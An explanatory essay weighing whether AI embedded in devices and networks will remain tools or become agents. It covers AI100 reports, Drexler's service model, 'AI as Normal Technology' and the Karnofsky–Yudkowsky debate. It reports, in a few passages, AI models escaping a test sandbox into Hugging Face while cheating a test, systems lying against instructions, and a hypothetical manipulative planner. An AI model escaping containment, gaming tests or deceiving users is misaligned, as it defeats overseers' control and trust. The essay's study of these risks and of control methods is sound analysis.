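# Will AI stay in networks and devices or become a hostile agent?

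## What the claim says and the four questions it combines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as recognising a voice or writing a computer program. Most people encounter it as *embedded AI*, a component inside a device, a network or a larger service. It unlocks phones, sorts mail, plans routes for delivery vans and helps grid operators forecast the next day's electricity demand.

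One common view is that AI will keep spreading through phones, vehicles, power grids and online services, and is therefore unlikely to become a malevolent being that acts on its own. People often put this loosely, but a more careful version is worth considering. General-purpose technologies tend to end up as parts of other machines. Buyers pay for a part that does its job under the control of the machine's owner, and hardly anyone wants one with its own goals. Engineers give each component a narrow task and an off switch that the component doesn't control. Malevolence requires wants and some understanding of the people to be harmed, and no amount of skill at a task like routing vans supplies either. The likely result is therefore a world full of AI that people have stopped noticing.

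Several researchers hold some version of this claim. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that malevolence needs intent, which machines lack, and that robots will become as ordinary as hand-held devices. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve a survival instinct. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, and later the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, described how AI could remain a set of tools. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, however, thought a large enough network might itself become a mind.

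### Where the claim comes from

The idea that technology can blend into its surroundings is older than today's AI. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) held that the most profound technologies are the ones that disappear. Mark Weiser founded ubiquitous computing, a field that aims to put computers into everyday things. His first example was writing, which now appears on street signs and candy wrappers and which people read without effort. His other example was the electric motor. Around 1900, a typical workshop had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. By Weiser's day, the shop manual of an ordinary car listed 22 motors, and a driver had no reason to think about any of them. He expected computers to disappear in the same way.

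Weiser was describing what happens to people's attention. A motor turns the same way whether or not anyone notices it, and a computer that nobody notices may be doing something very simple or very elaborate. His essay therefore supports the half of the claim about where AI will be, but not the half about what it will do there.

That half got its best-known backing from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which asks a panel of experts every five years where the field stands. In the first of its reports, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, went through eight areas of life, among them transportation, health care and home robots. They found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", they wrote, and nobody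 was likely to in the near future. What they expected by 2030 was a growing stock of useful applications, along with disruption to jobs. (Brooks sat on this panel, so his essay and its report are not quite two independent opinions.)

The 2016 finding described the machines of 2016 and the "near future" as seen from then, though people still quote it as a permanent result. The 2021 panel took a similar view. According to the World Economic Forum's (2021) summary, it considered worries about superintelligent machines premature and saw the real trouble as incompetent machines of less than human intelligence. The third panel, with twelve members led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published its report in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among its takeaways that risks once seen as pure science fiction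 are now emerging, and that cybersecurity is an area where powerful AI systems might themselves cause real-world harm. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Stanford AI100 report*. The panel's membership changes between reports, so the difference does not show one group changing its mind, but anyone who cites AI100 in support of the claim now has to specify the year.

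### Four questions in one sentence

The claim sets "AI in networks and devices" against "a malevolent being that acts on its own", as if a system had to be one or the other. It folds four questions together:

1. Where does the software run?
2. Is it an agent?
3. Is it hostile?
4. Does it do harm?

The second question depends on the difference between a tool and an agent. A *tool* returns an output when asked and leaves the choice of action to a person or another program. An *agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, adjusting them to what happens. A route planner that displays three routes is a tool, while software that picks one, drives a van along it and turns off when it meets a closed road is an agent.

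Many systems fall in between, and people draw the scale in different ways. Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School, speaking at a panel covered in Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026), put autocorrect at one end and a full agent with a name and a personality at the other. That scale reflects how products feel to their users more than what they can do, since a chat character with a personality may only answer questions while a nameless program works through a task list all weekend. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) instead uses a sliding scale of autonomy, and places the important change at systems that can make plans to suit their context in environments nobody specified beforehand. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, drew much the same line in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous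 AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, where he described a shift from systems that respond to prompts toward systems that plan and act with credentials and internet access, sometimes for days. The autonomy scale is more useful for judging danger because it tracks what a system can do unsupervised.

Even a Roomba is an agent in this sense, because it has a goal and adjusts to what happens. As Brooks described it in Robohub, it comes out on schedule and finds its way around furniture that somebody has moved. When its sensors detect the rattle of dirt in the airflow, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a set threshold. Yet it has no concept of humans, and it treats a foot and a table leg as the same obstacle. A system can therefore be an agent without having a mind, and much of the reassurance in this debate rests on the mistaken inference that a system without a mind cannot be an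 agent.

An *objective* is the quantity or outcome used to score a system's choices, in training or in use. *Optimisation* is searching among possible outputs or plans for one that scores high on the objective. A system can be a product of optimisation without optimising anything while it runs. For example, a smart speaker has a wake-word detector, a small program that detects the phrase that starts the voice assistant. Its developers optimised it heavily during training, adjusting its internal numbers until it made few errors on recorded speech. In use, it classifies each sound as a match or not, without searching among alternatives. A trading program is also a product of optimisation, but it may continue to optimise while it runs by comparing the expected profit of many possible orders every second.

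*Hostility* means wanting harm to someone for its own sake, rather than causing harm in pursuit of another goal. *Misalignment* is a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. If a trading program's owner wanted lawful profit and the program found a profitable way around the rules, it would be misaligned but not hostile.

Real cases also show that an AI can escape control without being hostile. In July 2026, two OpenAI models left the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), nobody had ordered them to do this, and they were trying to cheat on the test. Several AI researchers later discussed in AIhub (2026) whether "rogue" was a fair word for this. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University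 thought that in some sense it was, and compared the incident to a program that damages the file system before anyone manages to stop it. Programmers have dealt with runaway programs for decades without assuming that the programs were hostile.

With the terms in place, the four answers can go side by side.

| System | Where it runs | Agent? | Hostile? | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detector | On a phone or speaker | No, a tool | No | Small: it may start a recording nobody asked for |
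| Trading program | On a firm's servers, with a link to an exchange | Yes, within one narrow field | No | Heavy losses for its owner and others |
| Coding agent, which writes and runs software | In the cloud and on developers' machines | Yes, sometimes for hours or days | No | Deleted files, damage to other people's systems |
| Skynet, from the film *The Terminator* | Across a military computer network | Yes | Yes, in the popular image | Nuclear war |

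Every entry in the location column is a device or a network, including Skynet's, which Scientific American describes as an Internet-like defence system. The most famous hostile machine in fiction is an example of embedded AI, so "in the network" cannot be the alternative to "agent" or even to "hostile". The same article mentions HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on the crew to preserve itself. HAL is not hostile either by the definition above, because it kills people for being in its way.

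A tool with no agency can also do grave harm, as when a car's image classifier fails to detect a pedestrian. The 2021 panel had this sort of incompetence in mind. A machine that was hostile to everyone but controlled only a toaster could do almost no harm.

A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that the four questions are logically separate but their answers can still be correlated in practice, like height and shoe size. Perhaps software inside devices nearly always stays a tool because devices have narrow jobs. That may well be right, but the claim then becomes a forecast about what companies will build and how much freedom they will give it. Such a forecast needs evidence about companies, which the word "embedded" doesn't provide.

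### Two meanings of "more likely"

The word "likely" is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks AI is more likely to be a quiet component than a dangerous agent may mean that an AI system picked at random will probably be something like a spam filter. Hardly anybody disputes this. But they may instead be talking about whether any system anywhere will become dangerous, and we can't infer much about that from the typical system. For example, only a tiny minority of the programs ever written are viruses, but Dietterich said in the same AIhub conversation that he believes some old computer viruses have never been completely cleared from the internet.

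Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two readings can be. Suppose each deployment of AI has a one-in-a-million chance of turning dangerous. Suppose also that there are a million deployments, and that what happens in one has no bearing on the rest. A given deployment then stays safe with probability 0.999999. The probability that all of them stay safe is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, which comes to about 0.37. The chance of at least one dangerous case is the remainder, about 63%. In general, for a chance *p* per deployment and *n* deployments, it is

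1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and for small *p* this is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), so what counts is the product of the two numbers. With a hundred thousand deployments the answer falls to about 10%. With ten million it rises above 99.99%. In all these cases a randomly chosen system is safe 999,999 times in a million, and the person who said "AI will mostly be harmless components" was correct throughout.

The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured a rate of this kind. The assumption of independence is also false, which changes the result, because many deployments run copies of one model and copies share flaws. At the extreme, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy dangerous, and that otherwise no copy is dangerous. The chance of at least one dangerous case then drops from 63% to one in a million, but if the flaw exists, there are a million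 cases. In a more realistic middle case, there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that shows up once in every 100,000 deployments, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw. The average risk per deployment is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one case is now about 10%, and if the flaw exists, we should expect about ten cases. The overall expected number of dangerous cases is one in each version, but sharing a model makes dangerous cases less likely to occur at all and more numerous if they do.

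So the calculation shows that "nearly all AI will be harmless" does not imply "no AI will be dangerous", and much of the claim's popular appeal comes from assuming that it does. The calculation does not establish that a dangerous AI is probable. To settle the matter, we would need to know how large *p* is for the systems with real freedom to act, and how much damage a single case can do.

### Where the two sides part

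If the claim combines several questions, optimists and pessimists may mostly be talking past each other. Truong, Puranam and Koçak tested a similar idea in *Why They Disagree* (December 2025), using the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show on which many prominent figures in AI have appeared. A September 2026 revision extends the material to 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

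Their method treats an opinion as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. A premise can concern present facts, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value. Language models extracted the chains from summaries of what each guest had said about AI, and filled in unstated premises that the arguments needed. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision. For existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, this gave 209 conclusions. The researchers then matched every optimistic chain with every pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same person. Of 9,182 pairs, 7,526 had conflicting conclusions. For nearly all of these, the models located the premises that clashed and identified the root clashes, those that settling another clash would not resolve.

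Two people checked 200 of the extracted chains, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196. This is good evidence that the extraction is accurate, but weaker evidence for the sorting into roots, which depends more on the models' judgement, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. The podcast guests are also a sample of influential voices, not of researchers or the public.

Causal premises made up 40.1% of the root disagreements about existential risk, compared with the 28.6% expected from how often such premises occur. Forecasts made up 25.7%, compared with an expected 10.7%. Disputes over present facts made up 19.0%, about half the expected share, and disputes over values made up 11.1%. Definitions accounted for the remaining 4% or so. Clarifying the terms is worth doing, but on this evidence it will not resolve the disagreement.

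Truong and colleagues sum up the existential-risk debate as design versus emergence. They ask whether AI is an artefact its makers can anticipate and control, or a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what they can foresee. In six optimistic chains, speakers argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do existential harm because it is designed rather than evolved. In ten others, they argued instead that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the largest group of pessimistic chains, 14 from 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans. In another eleven, technology outpaces human oversight. Neither pessimistic argument assumes that AI would hate people, so pointing out that software bears no grudges does not answer either one.

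One pair in the study comes close to the claim about networks. LeCun held that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable through gradual development and countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, held that controlling superintelligence is effectively an unsolvable problem. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements were whether abilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether the old pattern of inventing a countermeasure for each new danger holds for dangers one cannot recover from, and whether a distributed ecosystem of good AIs could make catastrophic failures recoverable. The spread of AI matters a great deal to the last question because LeCun hopes other systems will repair the damage, not because it keeps any one system from being an agent. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure allows no second attempt.

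## The case that embedded AI remains a set of tools

The best evidence for the optimistic view is the huge number of AI components already in use that plainly could not turn against anyone. A good example is the wake-word detector that starts Siri, Apple's phone assistant, because the company's engineers explained how it works in *Hey Siri* (2017).

### Inside a wake-word detector

The microphone turns sound into 16,000 numbers per second. The first stage of processing cuts these into frames of about a hundredth of a second and works out which pitches are loud in each one. About twenty frames at a time, or 0.2 seconds of sound, then go into a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose weights the developers set during training. The smallest version has five layers of 32 units each. The network outputs a probability for each of about 20 classes of sound, which are the successive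 pieces of "Hey Siri", plus silence and other speech.

The pieces also have to come in the right order, so a second stage keeps a running score for each position in the phrase. Write *F*(*i*, *t*) for the score of position *i* at frame *t*, and *q*(*i*, *t*) for the logarithm of the probability that the network has just given to that piece of sound. The update is

*F*(*i*, *t*) = *q*(*i*, *t*) + max{ *s*(*i*) + *F*(*i*, *t*−1), *m*(*i*−1) + *F*(*i*−1, *t*−1) }

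The two terms in the brackets score two possibilities, that the speaker is still on the same piece of the phrase or that they have just moved on to it from the previous one. The program keeps the higher score. The constants *s* and *m* reflect how long each piece usually lasts. The score at the final position is high only when the speaker has just said the whole phrase in order.

If that final score is above a threshold, the low-power chip that runs the small network wakes the phone's main processor, which repeats the check with a larger network. Another step compares the voice with five samples that the owner recorded when setting up the phone. Sound that passes these checks goes to Apple's servers. If the full speech recogniser there transcribes it as something like "Hey Seriously", the server sends a cancellation signal and the phone goes back to sleep. A score just below the threshold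 makes the detector more sensitive for a few seconds, in case the owner tries again.

Nothing in this chain could support hostility. The detector has no lasting objective. For about a day of training, its developers aimed to bring the network's output close to 1 for the correct sound, but only the resulting weights reached the phone. The detector also has no model of its own future, since its input is a fifth of a second of sound and its memory consists of the running scores and that short spell of extra sensitivity. It cannot represent being switched off or resist it. It has no choice of means either, because it can only send the wake signal or not send it.

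Wanting to harm someone requires at least some way of representing that person. Further training wouldn't supply this, because a better wake-word detector is just one that makes fewer mistakes about two words. (Apple's team tested it on thousands of hours of podcasts and other speech because they wanted to measure false alarms as rare as one a week.)

The detector is safe because its job is narrow, not because it is inside a phone. The example shows that some embedded AI is harmless because of how it is built, but it leaves open whether engineers could build far more capable AI the same way.

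### Broad ability from bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could remain a set of tools all the way up to superintelligence. He opposed the picture of a single mind with its own goals that rewrites itself to become smarter and then acts on the world. He began with how people make AI. Developers do research, and the resulting products perform tasks for somebody, which he called providing services. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can also automate the tasks that make up AI research. Progress could then speed up enormously through a growing collection of tools for designing, testing and upgrading other tools, without any system rewriting itself.

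Once the collection includes a service that develops new ones, it can take on nearly any job. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In workshop slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote, "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually imagined as one system that can do whatever people can. In his model, the collection as a whole is general, and no single service needs to be.

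His main example is language translation. A translation service turns a text in one language into a text in another and then stops. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would help it, since people write about all of them. A superb translator might therefore contain more knowledge of the world than any human has. But developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency will make it use all of its computation for translating, because any computation spent on making plans for next week would be wasted.

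Drexler thinks people expect something more mind-like because they are reasoning from biology. An organism has to survive, learn from its own experience and look after itself. A driving system can learn from the pooled experience of a whole fleet, run only when somebody calls it, and leave the next version to a separate development process. Drexler also draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. People usually cite it to show that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal, but it equally allows for one whose only goal is to translate a page of text.

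I find no gap in the argument that high capability does not *require* open-ended goals.

Drexler's argument is less convincing on whether people will stop at building services. He thought they would have little reason to build open-ended agents, because services could supply everything of value that such agents would. That may be true for a factory owner, but someone who wants a program to make money by any means it can find, without further instructions, wants an open-ended agent, and services are a poor substitute. Drexler's slides describe the framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the prescriptive part only works if people follow it. Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, saw some merit in the ideas but thought that people should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's texts suggest.

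AI products have also changed since 2019. A single large language model can now translate, write code and explain a tax form, so AI looks less like a catalogue of separate services. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that very large models without goals would still supply most of the intelligence in such products. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a fixed body of data, then train it further to make it a useful chatbot. Barak calls the predictor an "intelligence forklift" and the rest a light adapter. He estimated that the forklift accounted for 99.9% of the computation in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. He thinks prediction on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he does not claim that a human must always be in the loop.

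The share of computation that went into prediction tells us little about what the finished system will do, though Barak may well be right about where the intelligence sits. A small component can direct a much larger one, as a driver steers a forklift. If anything, the large share spent on prediction suggests that turning a large model into an agent takes little further computation once the model has been trained.

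### When harmless services add up to an agent

The case for services has the same weak point, because a short program can combine a few services into a system that pursues a goal. One service might be a language model that takes a goal and a record of events so far and returns a suggested next step, while others search the web, run code and send email. The program asks the model for a step, calls the service that can carry it out, adds the result to the record, and repeats until the model returns "done".

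In symbols, let *g* be the goal, *h*(*t*) the record after *t* rounds, and *P* the planning model. Then each round consists of

*a*(*t*) = *P*(*g*, *h*(*t*)), and *h*(*t*+1) = *h*(*t*) followed by *a*(*t*) and its result.

*P* is a fixed function that answers one question and retains nothing afterwards, so on its own it is a tool, like the wake-word detector. But *g* stays the same between rounds, giving the loop a lasting objective. The record changes with events, and the next step depends on it. The loop can choose search, code or email as a means to that objective. A capable enough *P* could also account for how each step would affect the program itself. The loop can therefore have everything the wake-word detector lacked, even though each service in it is as bounded as before.

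Two of the example services in Drexler's report could be combined into a simple system that chooses actions by their consequences. One model predicts the outcome of an action, and another predicts whether people would approve of an outcome. Combining them would take a line of code that runs each available action through both models and picks the one with the highest predicted approval.

Drexler anticipated the objection that any system made of capable, rational parts should count as one big agent, and devoted a chapter to it. Proponents of this view can appeal to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways must be choosing the action with the highest expected utility, Σ *p*(*o*) *u*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* and *u*(*o*) is the value placed on it. Drexler replies that a system can meet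 this condition trivially, by never acting or by valuing all outcomes equally. Several utility-maximising systems together need not maximise anything, since there is no standard way to add up their utilities. Services can compete for a job or criticise each other's proposals, and a customer can consult a rival service, which would make no sense if they were all one agent. He also argues that fixed functions can't collude, because they can't negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes.

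This is a good answer to the claim that services *must* merge into an agent. The composition objection is only that they *can*, and Drexler agrees. He writes that combinations of services could "of course" implement complex agents, including a unitary AGI, and that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour must be a real concern. His point about competition also has little force against the loop above, where all the services work for one planner and the program passes messages between them, so no negotiation is needed.

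Boundaries inside the system are still an advantage. Each step in the loop passes from the planner to a service, and people can log it, block it or have a second system check it. A developer who provides search but not email removes one route to harm without having to understand the planner. Drexler also expects researchers to meet many small failures of this kind along the way, so that a powerful agent would not surprise an inexperienced world. But the boundaries only help if people keep them narrow and watch them, and a company has some reason not to, since every check slows the product down.

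Another way to resist the objection is to deny that the loop is an agent. Margaryan (2025) wrote *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, in response to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. She argues that agency requires forethought, intention, and the capacity to regulate and reflect on oneself, and that machines currently have none of these. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because collaborators need a comparable capacity for moral responsibility. She wants AI to be an advanced tool that people use for their own purposes.

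Her definition helps with questions of responsibility. If a loop like the one above empties someone's bank account, the people who built and ran it should answer for that, and calling the software an agent could help them avoid it. But the money is gone under either definition, so the stricter one gives no reason to expect less harm. When she calls AI a tool, she is also partly describing how people *should* design and govern it. She warns that as AI becomes embedded in every sphere of life, people may come to depend on it in ways that reduce their autonomy. Margaryan therefore sees embedding as a reason for vigilance, not for reassurance as in the popular claim.

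### Why people might keep control

If people can build agents out of tools, an optimist needs a reason to expect that people will stay in charge of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered one in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A "normal" technology in their sense can still be a major one, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class.

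Part of their case is that powerful technologies spread slowly. A new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change around it. Weiser took his example of a technology that disappears from electrification, whose benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

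They see the same thing in AI, especially where mistakes are costly. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to catch. The health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Even outside such areas, use was limited. A survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are two years old, and they measure how much people use AI more than how much freedom they give it.

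The other part of their case concerns power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. The usual worry is that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that this will lead to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about keeping capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more promising to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

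They do not want a human to approve every action, because either the human will approve actions without checking them or the company will lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods that engineers already use. The principle of least privilege limits a program's access to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make actions reversible. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can also oversee more capable ones. These methods all apply directly to the planner loop without relying on the planner to have good intentions.

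Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide much of the pressure to control AI, with regulation where markets fall short, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo had the strongest safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is visible, and a regulator can take the offending cars off the road. Companies have less incentive to control a software agent that harms strangers, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies have often raced to the bottom on safety when the harm fell on others. They also exclude military AI from their analysis. They allow that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and propose preventing such concentration of power.

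Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned goals a "speculative" risk because it depends on assumptions that may not hold for the systems people are building. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That is a much stronger claim than saying such control is possible, and a list of promising methods doesn't establish it.

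### Replies from people who expect faster change

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, replied that AI is profoundly abnormal. One of his main disagreements with Narayanan and Kapoor concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which then does the same. They had hardly discussed it. In their guide, they argue that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They also thought in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to such self-improvement, though judgements like this can date quickly. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved.

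Alexander also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human limits. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander answers that evolution on the African savanna put no particular pressure on humans to be the best possible forecasters, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability has always included tools as well as biology, and AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI.

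This reply is reassuring only if people working with AI do better than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that in chess, a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few important tasks are like chess, but Alexander thinks many could be. If he is right, a human supervisor may still have the authority to overrule an AI system but no good basis for deciding when to do it.

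Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, worries more directly about control. In an interview that Prospect quotes, he described AI systems telling what he was fairly sure were blatant lies, against their instructions. If systems can do this, passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But researchers did catch these cases, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to. Kokotajlo's forecasting record supports both sides. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, as he has conceded.

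The blogger oliviahelens, in her 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the original essay remains popular primarily because people, herself included, would like it to be true. That might explain the essay's readership, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument that AI's economic effects will be slow but was not reassured about its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in their response, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that the two issues are separate. Slow diffusion does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt the technology. Their defence against misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids,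 and better screening of synthetic biology orders. They prefer these measures to restrictions on what companies can release, partly because freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They admit that the US government has so far done little to build this resilience.

Their concession about misuse also applies to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, since it doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt it either. The guide's central premise is that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. Stricter permissions might have stopped them, so the break-in does not refute the idea that AI can be controlled without being aligned. But slow adoption in the wider economy did not prevent the break-in, because the models already had enough access to do damage.

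## Why tools are turned into agents, and how far this has gone

If a short program can make an agent out of tools, people could decline to write that program. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in 2012. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a small group that wanted any future superintelligence to have goals friendly to humans. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute planned for agents and had hardly considered tools.

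### The exchange of 2012

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky argued that tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, and differ only in whether they describe that action to a person or carry it out. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can build a system that does the calculation without carrying out the action.

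He thought this should be the default picture of AGI, because nearly all existing software ran as a tool or easily could. Even if the institute designed an agent's goals with great care and a hundred brilliant people checked the argument, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because nobody could test the theory before everything depended on it.

*Tools versus agents*, a later post about his distinction, shows its appeal with the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, to kill everyone and to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the plan to kill everyone, but a tool would only list the plans, and a person reading the list would cross that one off.

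Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that an instruction to only make suggestions is easy to give a machine in English but hard to express in mathematics. A planner that can solve problems humans can't has to predict the consequences of its plans, work out what the user wants, search an enormous number of possibilities and explain the result. An agent needs nearly all the same parts, so building a planner that doesn't carry out its plans avoids less of the difficulty than it seems to.

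Yudkowsky was especially worried about how the planner would explain its recommendations. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The real reason may be a calculation that no human can follow, in which case the user has to take the plan on faith. Designers could try to fix this by scoring the system on whether its users end up with accurate beliefs, but Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example to show how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system does nothing but display a message that death is certain. The patient despairs and dies, so the prediction comes true at no cost.

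This example works only if the system scores its words by what happens after somebody reads them. Karnofsky's tool instead scores the plan and just displays the report. The main question is whether a system that explains complicated plans well can be kept that simple. Developers now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which scores words by their effect on a reader, so Yudkowsky's worry applies to them better than the comparison with Google Maps does.

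Yudkowsky also doubted that software is naturally advisory. A car adjusts its fuel mix without input from the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice advisory software because it shows them its output.

### Why people let software act

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's theories, and that the remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a reasonable criticism of the institute's plans, but it doesn't refute the forecast that people will build agents. They can also have much milder motives than a race for power.

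Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that most people want to reach their destination, not to get good advice about the route. Advice leaves them with work that adds up.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the software needs 1 minute for each. Without review, it finishes in 20 minutes. If a person spends 10 minutes reviewing each step, the task takes 20 + (20 × 10) = 220 minutes, of which 200 are human work. Someone who could do the job by hand in three hours would lose time by using the software. Making the software ten times faster cuts the task to 2 minutes without review, but only to 202 minutes with it.

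Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *f* of the total time can't be shortened, speeding up everything else can make the whole at most 1/*f* times faster. In the example, *f* is 200/220, so even infinitely fast software would make the reviewed task only 1.1 times faster. A trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, and it may be competing with firms that have no supervisor.

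A person can also review only some of the work. One 10-minute review at the end gives a total of 30 minutes, and reviewing only the two steps that would be hard to undo gives 40. How much review makes sense depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. That may be acceptable for a draft spreadsheet, but not for the valves of a chemical plant. We should therefore expect the pressure to remove human reviewers to be strongest where mistakes do little harm or the harm falls on somebody else.

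People may also stop adding much to what the computer does, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede about chess. At first, grandmasters who played with computer help chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also argues that systems learn better when they can act. Suppose a system has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes, to within 0.001. With randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly 1,000 before one is likely to fall that close to the boundary. If it can choose its own examples, it asks about the midpoint, discards the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeats. Ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of examples falls from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the error allowed. Similarly, AlphaGo,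 DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began by learning to predict human moves but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from the human games.

But a system can learn by acting and still be a tool afterwards. The boundary-finder chose its own questions during training, yet the finished product only answers yes or no. Drexler's services allow for this. Learning gives developers a reason to let systems act in training, but customers want the finished product to act mainly because that saves time. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

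### How a language model becomes an agent

When Karnofsky and Yudkowsky debated tools and agents, it seemed that engineers would have to design an agent from scratch. Today, engineers usually build one by having a language model control a loop like the one that turns separate services into an agent, and by giving the model instructions, tools and memory.

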